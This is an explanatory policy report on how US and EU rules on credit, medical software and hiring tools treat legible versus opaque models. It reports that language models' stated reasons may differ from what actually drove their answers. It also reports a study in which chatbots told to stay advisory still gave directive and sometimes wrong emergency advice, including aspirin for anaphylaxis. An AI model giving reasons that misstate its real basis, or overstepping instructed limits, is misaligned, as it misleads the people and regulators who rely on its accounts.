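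With a scorecard, the lender can work out the reasons by subtraction. The official commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable methods. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Suppose the pass mark is 160 and an applicant scores 110:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, people who just passed | Average, all applicants |
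|---|---|---|---|
| Share of card limit used | 20 | 45 | 40 |
| Missed payments | 30 | 40 | 60 |
| Length of credit history | 25 | 40 | 35 |
| Time in current job | 35 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 110 | 160 | 175 |

Under the first method, the main reason is card use, with a gap of 25 points, followed by the short credit history. Under the second, the main reason is missed payments, with a gap of 30 points, followed by card use. A lender that gives two reasons could lawfully send either pair. So even a lender with a legible design has some choice about what to tell people, but anyone with the table and the averages can repeat the subtraction and find the other method's reasons.

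Boosted trees don't assign each factor its own score to subtract, so their owner needs an attribution method to create those scores. The commentary describes two methods that assume such scores exist, and it also accepts any other method that gives "substantially similar" results. The owner must therefore show that an after-the-fact explanation gives results similar to those of a calculation the model can't perform.

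The CFPB addressed this problem in two circulars, which explain how it interprets the law. In May 2022, it said that a lender can't excuse a missing or vague reason by claiming that its model is too complex to understand. It added that after-the-fact explanation methods only approximate a model, that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, and that this may be impossible for less interpretable models. In September 2023, it warned lenders not to pick the closest item from its sample list of reasons when the real reason was more specific. For example, a lender that cut someone's credit because of what they bought would have to give more detail than "purchasing history".

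It is unclear how far the current CFPB would act on either circular. It withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, and its priorities have changed greatly since 2023. But the circulars only interpreted the regulation, so the duty to give specific and accurate reasons does not depend on them. The National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the April 2026 rule, reports in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the rule left the provision on refusal notices unchanged.

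The language model is the hardest case because, as AlMarri and colleagues found, the reasons it writes may not be the ones that determined its answer. A lender that copied those reasons into a refusal notice would risk breaking the rule whenever they differed from the actual ones.

Regulation B also distinguishes between statistical and "judgmental" systems, and this distinction favours learned models over handwritten ones. A statistical system must be based on a comparison of creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants, and the lender must validate it by accepted methods and revalidate it periodically. Every other system is judgmental. The distinction matters most for age, which a statistical system may use directly to predict repayment as long as it doesn't count age against applicants aged 62 or over. In a judgmental system, a lender may consider age only as it bears on another element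 of creditworthiness, such as whether the applicant will retire before the loan ends.

The fitted scorecard and the boosted trees can score a 22-year-old's age directly, but the committee's scorecard can't. This gives lenders a reason to fit their models to data, though not to make them opaque. Compliance is also easier to prove with the fitted scorecard than with the trees, because an examiner can check that its line for age never penalises people over 62. In the trees, the effect of age may depend on dozens of other facts. A general-purpose language model that nobody has validated on the lender's own kind of applicants would probably count as judgmental. The lender would then have to show that the model was not using age directly, even though the file it gave the model may contain a date of birth.

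### Choosing among valid explanations

Lenders can also explain a refusal with a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have led to approval. There are usually many such changes. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the lender chooses the one that suits it. In the paper's opening example, a lender tells a rejected woman that she would have qualified if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. This is true, but she would also have qualified if she had been a man.

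Under one definition, an explanation is cherry-picked if it isn't the best one by the lender's own standard. This is harder to check than it sounds, because the lender can change the standard afterwards. In one example, the applicant is a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. Any of five sets of changes would get her approved. If the best explanation is the one that alters the fewest facts, the lender should tell her that she would have been approved as a man earning €28,000, which alters two. The lender would prefer to tell her that she needed a permanent job, an income of €26,000 and to be a year older, which alters three.

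It can do so by claiming to prefer the explanation closest to her present situation. A common way to measure closeness is to rescale income and age so that each runs from 0 to 1 across the examples, and to count a change of sex or job type as 1. The distances are then

be a man earning €28,000: √(1² + 0.3²) ≈ 1.044

permanent job, €26,000, aged 31: √(1² + 0.1² + 0.2²) ≈ 1.025

The second explanation is now the best by 0.02, and the letter no longer mentions sex. Both standards are reasonable, and an auditor who saw only the second standard would find nothing wrong.

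Hinns and colleagues gave auditors three levels of access, from the explanation alone to the whole procedure that generated it. Even with full access, detection of cherry-picked explanations was "extremely limited" in practice. Honest explanations vary so much with the method and its settings that the cherry-picked ones did not stand out on the usual measures of quality. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend fixing the procedure in advance and making it reproducible.

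A scorecard has just as many counterfactuals, and its owner could choose among them in the same way. But an auditor with the table could see whether sex carried points without relying on the explanations. An auditor of the trees could change the sex on a sample of files and rerun the model. This would reveal the use of sex if it was an input, but not if the model had inferred it from other facts. The freedom to choose explanations therefore helps a lender hide things mostly when the design is also hard to read.

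### What an investigator can find

If a scorecard uses a protected trait or an obvious proxy for one, anyone who reads the scorecard can see it. Boosted trees can reconstruct a protected trait from variables correlated with it, and people can usually detect this only by comparing results across groups.

Until July 2026, federal credit rules gave investigators a way to act on such a comparison. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the rule that removed disparate impact, describes how the doctrine entered the regulation. The Federal Reserve, which wrote the regulation at the time, adopted disparate impact in 1977 as the "effects test", relying on congressional reports that pointed to *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the Supreme Court case that established the doctrine in employment. The commentary warned that neutral factors in credit scoring systems could be open to challenge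 under the test.

In April 2025, an executive order directed agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability wherever they could. The new Regulation B states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the law it implements, does not provide for the effects test. Neutral criteria are now unlawful only if they act as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people because of a protected trait. The CFPB had changed its practice before the rule took effect. It told Congress in its spring 2026 report that it was no longer using disparate impact and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to the law firm Venable's summary, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

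In the terms of Lambin and Raizonville's model, the effects test limited how much the chance of detection depended on legibility, because counting approvals works on any design. Investigators must now look for evidence of intent in the rules themselves and in the records of how people made them. Unintended disparities no longer breach the regulation, so every lender is less exposed. But the owners of opaque models gained more, because evidence of intent was less of a threat to them.

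Intent depends on who made the choice as well as on legibility. If a committee's scorecard deducts points for certain postcodes, someone proposed the deduction and others approved it, perhaps in minutes that a claimant can obtain. If analysts fitted the scorecard, they can say the deduction came from the data, but they still chose to include postcode in the regression and saw the result. With the trees, it's possible that nobody noticed the effect of postcode. However, SR 26-2 encourages banks to document and validate both kinds of fitted model, and a validation report that mentions a racial disparity is evidence of what the bank knew.

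The language model exposes the lender to more legal risk than its opacity suggests. The lender's instructions to the model are in plain text, and telling it to be wary of certain neighbourhoods would be as damaging as a line in a scorecard. The model may also receive applicants' names, which the trees normally don't. An investigator with access could repeat Tripathy and Buckmann's test by submitting identical files under different names. If approval rates were equal, as they were in that test, the lender could cite this in its defence, and a claimant would struggle to prove intent from a trace of the names inside the model.

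Legibility can also protect a lender. A lender whose scorecard has no suspicious lines can show it to a judge and largely settle the question of disparate treatment. A lender using the tree model can produce a list of inputs, which is nearly as good when the only question is whether the lender used a forbidden trait. Legibility is therefore a smaller advantage here than it would be under a stricter rule.

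The change is also narrower than it seems. NCLC points out that the Fair Housing Act still allows disparate impact claims over mortgages, because the Supreme Court upheld such claims in 2015, although the housing department has proposed repealing its own regulation on them. Several states, including California, Illinois and New York, also have strong laws, some of which cover credit cards and car loans. Private claimants can also ask a court to reject the bureau's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

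That question is already before one court. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in May 2026, before the suit that Rouzer described in October. Two of the four, BLDS and SolasAI, sell statistical testing that lenders have less reason to buy if disparities no longer matter. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to block the rule during the case, so it has been in force since 21 July. The Consumer Finance Monitor, a law firm's blog, reports that written arguments run until 12 January 2027 and expects the losing side to appeal.

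The partial retreat is close to the test described at the start, in which a rule changes the relative burden on a known date for only some organisations. Since July, card and personal lenders in states without their own disparate impact laws have faced no disparate impact liability under Regulation B, while mortgage lenders still face it under the Fair Housing Act. If liability drives the choice of design, card and personal lenders in those states should now move towards opaque models faster than mortgage lenders. The comparison would be imperfect because the housing department is retreating too and mortgage lenders often rely on the scoring systems of the agencies that buy their loans. Less than five months have passed, too little time for most banks to replace a credit model.

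### Explanations and trade secrets in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies extra protections to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, whatever the method. It covers a committee's scorecard that a computer applies without human involvement in the same way as a language model. The AI Act, by contrast, covers only systems that meet its definition of AI.

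The first of the two rulings, *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), was about whether the credit agency or the bank had made the decision to refuse a loan. SCHUFA is Germany's main credit agency. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score, and she asked the agency how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

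In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU held that a credit agency itself makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which the lender "draws strongly". The Court reasoned that otherwise the agency would owe the applicant no explanation because it hadn't made the decision, and the lender couldn't give one because it didn't know how the score worked. Lenders therefore can't avoid the duty to explain by buying a score their staff don't understand. The agency also needs a legal basis for this kind of scoring, such as the person's explicit consent or a national law that authorises it.

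The second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), dealt with what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, and the customer asked for the logic behind the assessment. In February 2025, the Court held that the agency must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that telling the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result might be sufficient.

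A scorecard's owner can meet this standard by showing the applicant a short table and pointing to the lines that mattered. The owners of the trees and the language model can also meet it, or come close, by changing some facts and running the model again, because the Court's suggestion is a counterfactual explanation. Such explanations leave the room for selection that Hinns and colleagues describe. If courts and regulators accept one well-chosen example, the ruling will give lenders little reason to prefer a legible design. But if they insist on the word "actually", a lender will have to show that its account matches the model, which is much easier with a scorecard.

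The Court ruled that an agency that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access wherever it would endanger a trade secret, but the Court ruled that national law can't settle the matter in advance. The rule applies to every design but probably puts a scorecard's owner at greater risk, because the table may be the whole secret and a competitor could copy it from one page, while an explanation of one decision by a 500-tree model reveals very little.

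In 2025, SCHUFA announced a more legible score, made up of 12 criteria with points that consumers can look up and add up themselves. It did so after a court had made it answerable for its scoring, and it did not have to give up automated scoring. The ruling may not have been the cause, since SCHUFA had been under public pressure over its secrecy for years.

### The designs side by side

The credit rules point in both directions, but those with the most legal force favour legible designs. Every US lender must give accurate reasons for its decisions, which gets harder as the model becomes less legible. The same is true of the European duty if courts apply it strictly. SR 26-2 treats a fitted scorecard worse than a language model, but a bank risks little by falling short of it. The strongest advantage of opaque designs is lower legal exposure, and this advantage grew in July 2026, mainly for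 US lending outside mortgages. A card lender would therefore find it easier to give accurate reasons with a fitted scorecard, but would face less legal exposure with boosted trees. How that advantage compares with the difficulty of explaining a complex model depends on how often claimants sue and how closely anyone checks the reasons in refusal letters, neither of which can be determined from the text of the rules.

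| Design | Scope: is it a "model" under SR 26-2? | Duty: giving reasons under Regulation B | Exposure: evidence of intent in US law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard set by a committee | No, if no statistical, economic or financial theory lies behind it | Light. Reasons come from the table. Age can't earn or lose points directly | Highest. Each line is visible, and someone chose it |
| Scorecard fitted to data | Yes | Light. Reasons come from subtraction, with some choice of comparison group | High. Each line is visible, but the points came from data |
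| Boosted trees | Yes, with more testing because of their complexity | Heavy. The lender must choose and defend an attribution method | Low. Proxies show mainly in outcomes, which count for less since July 2026 |
| Language model | No, if it counts as generative AI, though OCC examiners have a separate framework | Heaviest. Its stated reasons may not be the real ones | Low to moderate. The model is unreadable, but the lender's instruction is plain text |

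## Medical software rules compared across designs

Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some decision-support software, which helps clinicians decide how to care for a patient, is no longer legally a medical device in the US. One condition is that the clinician can independently review the basis of the software's recommendations, so the exemption appears to reward legible designs. US bank guidance, by contrast, leaves out generative AI.

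The exemption is valuable to a software maker because it removes three duties that apply to moderate-risk devices. Before selling such a device, a company usually has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the device is as safe and effective as a similar product already on the market. The company must also run a quality system and report serious harms.

### The four criteria

The FDA's current account of the exemption is in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance from January. The guidance is not binding, but the criteria come from the statute. Software is exempt only if its maker intends it to meet all four:

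1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment that measures the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
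4. It enables that professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The first criterion depends on the software's input, not its design. Software that measures a nodule on a CT scan is a device whether it uses a neural network or simple geometry. The FDA treats one laboratory glucose result as medical information, but repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern. A program that warns a doctor whenever the monitor's reading falls below a fixed number is therefore a device, even though its rule fits on one line. A boosted-tree model that uses the single laboratory result could still be exempt. The FDA's stated reason is that it has for many years regulated software that analyzes images and signals.

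The third criterion excludes tools for patients. One of the FDA's examples is software that calculates a diabetic patient's mealtime insulin from carbohydrates, blood glucose and planned exercise. A pharmacist could check the arithmetic by hand, but the software is a device because a patient uses it. The FDA does not enforce device requirements for some low-risk patient software, under separate policies.

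Software also fails the third criterion if it gives a specific directive instead of options. Under the January guidance, however, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is a tool that predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA would regulate the same tool if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours.

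### What a doctor must be able to review

The FDA asks for considerably less than a literal reading of the fourth criterion, which might require a model that a doctor can follow from input to recommendation. It recommends that the maker identify the intended users and patients, list the inputs and explain why they matter, and describe in plain language how it developed and validated the algorithm. This description can give "AI/ML techniques" as the general approach, with as much detail as the intended user needs. The maker should also tell doctors what data it used, so that they can judge whether the data resemble their own patients, and how the software performed in clinical studies.

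These recommendations are the same for simple and complex software, and for proprietary and published methods. Developers can also use other approaches that achieve the same result. The FDA's interpretation of the fourth criterion therefore rewards disclosure and explanation, which a developer can provide even for a model whose internal workings nobody can interpret.

The FDA comes closest to requiring legibility when it discusses the individual patient. It believes doctors will understand a recommendation better if they can see how the software applied its logic to that patient. Software based on a guideline can list the conditions the patient met. The maker of a boosted-tree model would need an after-the-fact explanation. Such an explanation may not match the model, a problem the CFPB raised with lenders in 2022, and the FDA's guidance includes no test for this.

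Even a readable tool can count as a device if it supports urgent decisions. The FDA thinks that a doctor making a time-critical decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation and more likely to accept it uncritically. One of its examples is software that takes a radiologist's score of a suspected stroke patient's head scan and uses a scoring algorithm to decide whether the doctor should start a particular drug. The FDA classifies this software as a device, although the scoring algorithm could be a short table. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the FDA moved its treatment of urgency from the third criterion to the fourth without explaining when a decision counts as time-critical.

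### One question, three products

A doctor deciding what follow-up a woman needs after her annual mammogram could use a guideline-based calculator, a learned risk model or a general-purpose chatbot.

The calculator reads the patient's family history, earlier mammogram results and genetic test from her record, and applies a published guideline. The FDA lists a very similar tool among its examples of exempt software, provided that it also meets the fourth criterion. The calculator can meet that criterion by citing the guideline and showing which of its conditions the patient met.

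In another FDA example, a model trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites uses the patient's record and the radiologist's report to give the doctor a list of options. The label describes the software's purpose, users and outputs. The FDA still considers the software a device because the doctor cannot tell which information the model uses, cannot judge whether the training and validation data represent their own patients, and is not told which variables most influenced the recommendation. The maker could fix the first two problems with better documentation and the third with an attribution method, without replacing the model with a more legible one.

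A user could give a chatbot the same record and ask it the same question. If the maker sold it for this purpose, the chatbot would have trouble meeting the fourth criterion. Users can enter almost anything, so the maker could not easily list the inputs or describe validation for each use. The chatbot might cite a guideline and give fluent reasons, but, as in lending, these may not be the real reasons for its answer. In practice, the maker of a general-purpose chatbot avoids these problems by stating that it is not for medical decisions.

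| Product | Doctor asks, using the written record | Software reads the mammogram itself | Patient asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline calculator | Exempt if it shows how the guideline applies | Device | Device, though the FDA may not enforce the rules if risk is low |
| Learned risk model | Exempt if well documented and explained, otherwise a device | Device | Device, though the FDA may not enforce the rules if risk is low |
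| General-purpose chatbot with a medical disclaimer | Unregulated in practice | Unregulated in practice | Unregulated in practice |

Among products sold to doctors for a medical purpose, the scope test mildly favours legible designs, because their makers can explain them more cheaply. But the least regulated product is also the least legible. It faces less regulation because its maker disclaims a medical purpose, which a company selling a mammogram calculator could not plausibly do.

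### Intended use

A product is a medical device under US law if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The FDA therefore considers a product's purpose first, and the four criteria matter only for software with a medical purpose. As a result, two products that give a doctor the same advice can have different legal status.

Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether chatbots could keep their answers within the exemption. They used the 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama-3, both now old. They told each model that it was assisting in a doctor's office and lacked FDA authorisation, so it could support a professional's judgement but not give specific directives, especially in emergencies.

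Each model then received three requests in each of five specialties. The first asked for advice on preventive care, and the second described an emergency: cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis, stroke or an opioid overdose. The third was a plea from a "desperate intern" who did not know what to do. The researchers ran every scenario five times, so each model gave 25 responses to each type of request. They then repeated the experiment after giving the models 48 examples from the FDA's guidance.

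| Request | GPT-4, device-like responses | Llama-3, device-like responses |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 52% |
| Intern's plea | 80% | 36% |
| Emergency, with FDA examples | 100% | 52% |
| Intern's plea, with FDA examples | 68% | 76% |

The FDA's examples made no overall difference in emergencies, and Llama-3's rate for the intern's plea doubled. With 25 responses in each cell, the smaller differences may be chance, but the failure in emergencies is clear. Weissman and colleagues judged all the advice clinically appropriate, which is hard to reconcile with their list of recommendations, where Llama-3 suggests aspirin for anaphylaxis and for an opioid overdose.

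The study tested whether the models gave specific or urgent directions, not whether a doctor could review the basis of their answers. It also used the FDA's 2022 guidance, although emergency advice would fail under the 2026 version too. Newer models may follow such instructions better. In Penn LDI's interview *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*, Weissman added that neither a "time critical emergency" nor understanding the basis of a recommendation is clearly defined. Even so, the experiment shows that a chatbot can do what the FDA regulates in other software and still fall outside the rules because of its disclaimer.

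That position became harder to defend in January 2026, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets people upload their health records and ask about test results. OpenAI says the service is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. *OpenAI once again makes the case for giving ChatGPT your health records* (Campbell, 2026) reports that OpenAI began offering it to all US adults in July.

Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* that the disclaimer should not decide whether a chatbot is a medical device. The FDA can infer a maker's intent from any relevant source, including a product's design and the maker's knowledge of how customers use it. They reason that if OpenAI knows people will ask about a persistent cough and does not prevent it, diagnosis is part of the intended use. But people have long typed symptoms into search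 engines, and if knowledge of that use were enough, too many products would count as devices. Inviting users to upload medical records is stronger evidence of a medical purpose.

The same gap exists in Europe. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a review of work on patient information, finds that existing device rules cover language models intended to influence clinical decisions. It also finds that general-purpose models carry disclaimers against such use, but that the public increasingly uses them this way.

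### A language model around a readable calculation

UpDoc has taken a product with a language model through the FDA's device process. The product is an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. The FDA received the application on 29 September 2025 and cleared the app as a drug-dose calculator 85 days later, according to the agency's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2025). UpDoc announced the clearance in June 2026. The company says this was the first cleared software with patient-facing language models, according to *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026), a note by the law firm McGuireWoods.

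In UpDoc's app, a doctor sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the rule for adjusting the dose. Patients report their readings and symptoms by voice or text, and software separate from the language model calculates the next dose from the doctor's settings. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists no clinical studies and relies on software documentation and on tests of whether patients and doctors could use the app safely. UpDoc can make certain later changes under a plan the FDA has already approved, but these must preserve "deterministic insulin dosing logic", which always gives the same dose for the same inputs.

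The summary mentions a "Conversation Service" but never a language model. This may be why MedTech Dive could report, after UpDoc's announcement, that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. The consultancy Innolitics, in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), was at first unsure whether the announcement referred to the December clearance or a later one. The law firm Steptoe, in *The Weekly Inference*, treats the announced clearance as the December one.

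Innolitics thinks the fixed dosing logic is probably why UpDoc could use the ordinary route, which compares a product with an existing one, instead of the route for new types of device. It advises other developers to keep language models out of final clinical decisions unless they can validate that use. If Innolitics is right about the route, the device process rewards a legible core, even when the system around it is opaque. The evidence for this is one clearance and the opinion of a firm that sells regulatory advice. Even with a readable dosing rule, the language model might misunderstand a patient's glucose reading and pass the wrong number to the calculation.

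### The FDA's paper on generative AI

In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on a possible approach to medical devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, changes no policy and leaves open whether the FDA has the legal authority to carry out its ideas.

According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA's paper would rate each software function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. A cardiovascular risk score counts as information that doesn't tell anyone what to do. Telling a patient with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department ranks higher, and starting treatment without supervision ranks higher still. The evidence a maker needs would depend on this rating, not on whether the product contains a language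 model.

The FDA would then test the finished product roughly as medicine tests doctors, first with standardised questions and then in more realistic settings. Innolitics lists ten things the benchmarks might measure, including whether the device recognises emergencies, stays within its intended scope, admits uncertainty and works equally well for different groups of patients. The list does not include whether a person can read how the device reached an answer. Clinical confirmation could range from replaying old cases to a prospective trial, and the FDA would continue to monitor the device after sale.

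Such an approach would let opaque models reach the market without anyone having to explain them. It would not necessarily favour them, because a generative device might have to pass many tests that a guideline calculator could skip. In her commentary *Regulating a Moving Target*, device specialist Lenz (2026) thinks the premarket proposals mostly fit the FDA's existing processes. She is more doubtful about accepting less evidence before sale in exchange for monitoring afterwards. She notes that the FDA has offered that exchange before but, in her experience, has been reluctant to go through with it.

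The paper does little to settle the status of consumer chatbots. It applies only to functions that already meet the definition of a device, as the law firm Hall Render points out in *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). For those functions, advising the user to talk to a doctor would not make an answer less directive. But a chatbot whose maker successfully disclaims a medical purpose would not be rated for risk at all.

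The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, the regulatory affairs professional society. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two-part risk rating but wants the framework to exclude software that falls outside the statutory definition. Hospitals' and doctors' groups are more concerned about who answers for mistakes. They want developers to be responsible for generative devices because, they argue, developers are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, 2026). The same concern applies to the existing exemption, which assumes that the doctor has reviewed the advice and judged it independently. The doctor must then defend a decision based on a model they may know only from a plain-language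 summary.

### Documentation in health records

Separate federal rules apply to companies that make certified electronic health record systems. In a 2024 rule, HTI-1, the federal health IT office required these companies to give users information about the decision-support tools they supply. For a tool based on a guideline or expert consensus, they must provide 13 items, including a citation, the tool's developer, its funding and whether it uses patient data such as race or age. For a predictive tool, they must provide 31, including details of its training data, validation and fairness testing. They must also assess and manage the risks of their predictive tools.

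A tool is predictive under this rule if its algorithm derived relationships from training data. A points table that researchers fitted to patient records therefore needs the same 31 items of information as a neural network, while a similar table written by a committee needs only 13. Like Regulation B's treatment of age, the rule separates handwritten from learned systems, but this rule favors the handwritten ones. It gives developers some reason to use a guideline, but their only reason under the rule to choose a legible learned model over an opaque one is that the legible model may be easier to document. A doctor who opens a chatbot in a separate browser window gets none of this information.

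In December 2025, the same office proposed removing these "model card" requirements as part of HTI-5, a larger deregulatory rule. Repeal would end the difference in paperwork between the two kinds of tool. The FDA's fourth criterion would still give makers of exempt software a reason to provide much of the same information.

### A visible race coefficient and a hidden bias

Two cases from before 2025 show how exposure worked for a published formula and a commercial score. Doctors estimate kidney function from a patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product. The standard equation from 2009 multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black, because Black participants in the underlying studies had higher creatinine on average at the same measured kidney function. For two patients with identical test results, age and sex, the equation could give 18 for the one who was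 not Black and 20.9 for the one who was. US patients can start to accumulate waiting time for a transplant at 20 or below, so only the patient who was not Black would qualify.

Anyone could read the race multiplier in the kidney equations, which made it easy to criticise. Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital, stopped using race in its kidney estimates in 2017. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones, 2020) listed race-adjusted tools from across medicine, including the kidney equations. In 2021, a task force of the two main US kidney organisations recommended a new equation without race. A Black patient later sued a hospital and the organisation that ran the transplant waiting list over the old equation.

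Because the use of race was visible, the repair was also easier. From 2023, transplant centres had to recalculate old results for Black patients and restore the waiting time they had lost. More than 14,000 patients had regained time by early 2024. Researchers could also measure and debate the new equation's errors. Inker and colleagues found in 2021 that it underestimated kidney function in Black patients by a median of 3.6 units and overestimated it in others by 3.9. But race had been visible in the standard equations since 1999, and the profession took more than twenty years to remove it.

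The commercial score did not use race. Hospitals used it to choose patients for programmes that gave extra help to people with complex needs. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) obtained the score's inputs and outputs, along with patient outcomes, from a large hospital. Among patients with scores high enough for automatic referral, Black patients had 26 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients. The score predicted future medical costs, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of referred patients who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

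This bias also drew blame once researchers found it. New York regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary sold the score, and demanded an investigation. The developer worked with the researchers on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84 percent. Both the visible and the hidden bias therefore led to blame and some repair, but they differed in who could start the process. A medical student could object to the kidney multiplier after reading one line. A patient whom the score had passed over could not have recalculated it, and its flaw was found only because a research team had access to records on nearly 50,000 patients.

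The two biases had different sources, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of legibility. The kidney equation used race as an input, while the commercial score predicted the wrong outcome, cost. A 12-line scorecard that predicted cost would have had the same bias without any line looking suspicious, although a reader who knew what it predicted might have guessed the problem.

In 2024 the US health department issued an anti-discrimination rule for hospitals and other providers that receive federal money. It required them to make reasonable efforts to find decision-support tools that use race, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. That search would have found the old kidney equation but not the cost-based score. The rule prohibited discrimination through any tool, so it covered the score too, but hospitals had no equally simple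 way to find it. A hospital that replaced a formula that used race with a learned model that didn't use it would have had fewer tools to review, even if the new model treated Black patients worse.

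## Which hiring tools the law covers

An employer that finds hiring software too burdensome can go back to having people read CVs. A definition of covered tools therefore has to distinguish software from human judgement as well as one kind of software from another, and employers may have reasons to switch in either case.

Suppose a company receives thousands of applications for call-centre jobs. It could screen them in any of these ways:

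- A cut-off. A manager tells the software to reject anyone with less than two years' experience.
- A regression score. A program fits weights to the records of past hires, and the software scores each applicant.
- A language model's ranking. The model reads the CVs, and the company interviews the top 50.
- An advisory ranking. A recruiter sees the same list but may ignore it.

### Who chose the weights

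New York City's Local Law 144 (2021) regulates "automated employment decision tools". Employers may use one only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city. The law covers software "derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence" that produces a score, classification or recommendation, if the employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making".

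The statute does not define the four methods. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined them in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). A method counts if it generates a prediction or classification and "a computer at least in part identifies the inputs", their relative importance and any other parameters, in order to improve accuracy.

The cut-off fails this test because a manager chose both the input and the threshold. It is exempt even if it rejects most applicants by itself or rejects many more women than men. The exemption depends on how the rule was chosen, not on how simple it is. If a program had chosen the same two-year threshold by finding the length of experience that best predicts who stays in the job, the law could apply. A complicated set of 300 handwritten rules would be exempt. The statute lists calculators and spreadsheets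 as exempt, but only if they neither support the decision nor materially affect anyone.

The regression score is probably covered. In an ordinary regression, an analyst picks the inputs and the computer sets only their weights, so an employer could argue that the computer has not "identified" the inputs. The words "at least in part" count against that argument, and so does the history of the rule. Comments on the second draft, the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, show that the draft had a further condition involving cross-validation, which means testing a model on data not used to fit it. The department dropped the condition and said it meant to expand the definition.

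The language model's ranking is covered too. The department's examples of covered outputs include a ranking of candidates by how well their cover letters match the job description. If the model instead wrote a paragraph about each applicant's strengths, with no score or recommendation, the company could argue that the law didn't apply, because it covers only tools that produce a "simplified output". Auditors would find such paragraphs harder to test than a ranking, so in this case the law's definition may favour the less legible product.

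The audit is no easier or harder for an opaque model, because the auditor doesn't need to examine how the model works. The auditor works out what share of each group the tool selected or scored above the median, then divides each share by the highest one. In one of the department's examples, a tool that scores "culture fit" puts 75 percent of Hispanic men above the median but only 35 percent of white men, so the ratio for white men is 0.47. The notice is slightly harder to write for an opaque model, because the employer must tell candidates which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess.

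Employers don't have to act on a poor result, according to the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions. But they must publish it, and *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of employers' responses to the law, warns that publishing it may expose them to liability under other laws. Employers whose tools fall outside the law's definition don't have to publish a ratio.

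### How much the tool has to count

The department also gave "substantially assist or replace" a narrow meaning. An employer meets this part of the test only if it relies solely on the tool's output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors. The department's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023) includes an example of overruling, in which people choose ten applicants to interview and software then removes those who are not a "good fit".

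In the call-centre example, the regression score and the language model's ranking meet this part of the test if nothing else decides who gets an interview. The advisory ranking does not meet it if the recruiter also considers experience, location and a phone call, and gives the ranking no more weight than any of these. In that case, the company does not have to arrange an audit or give notice.

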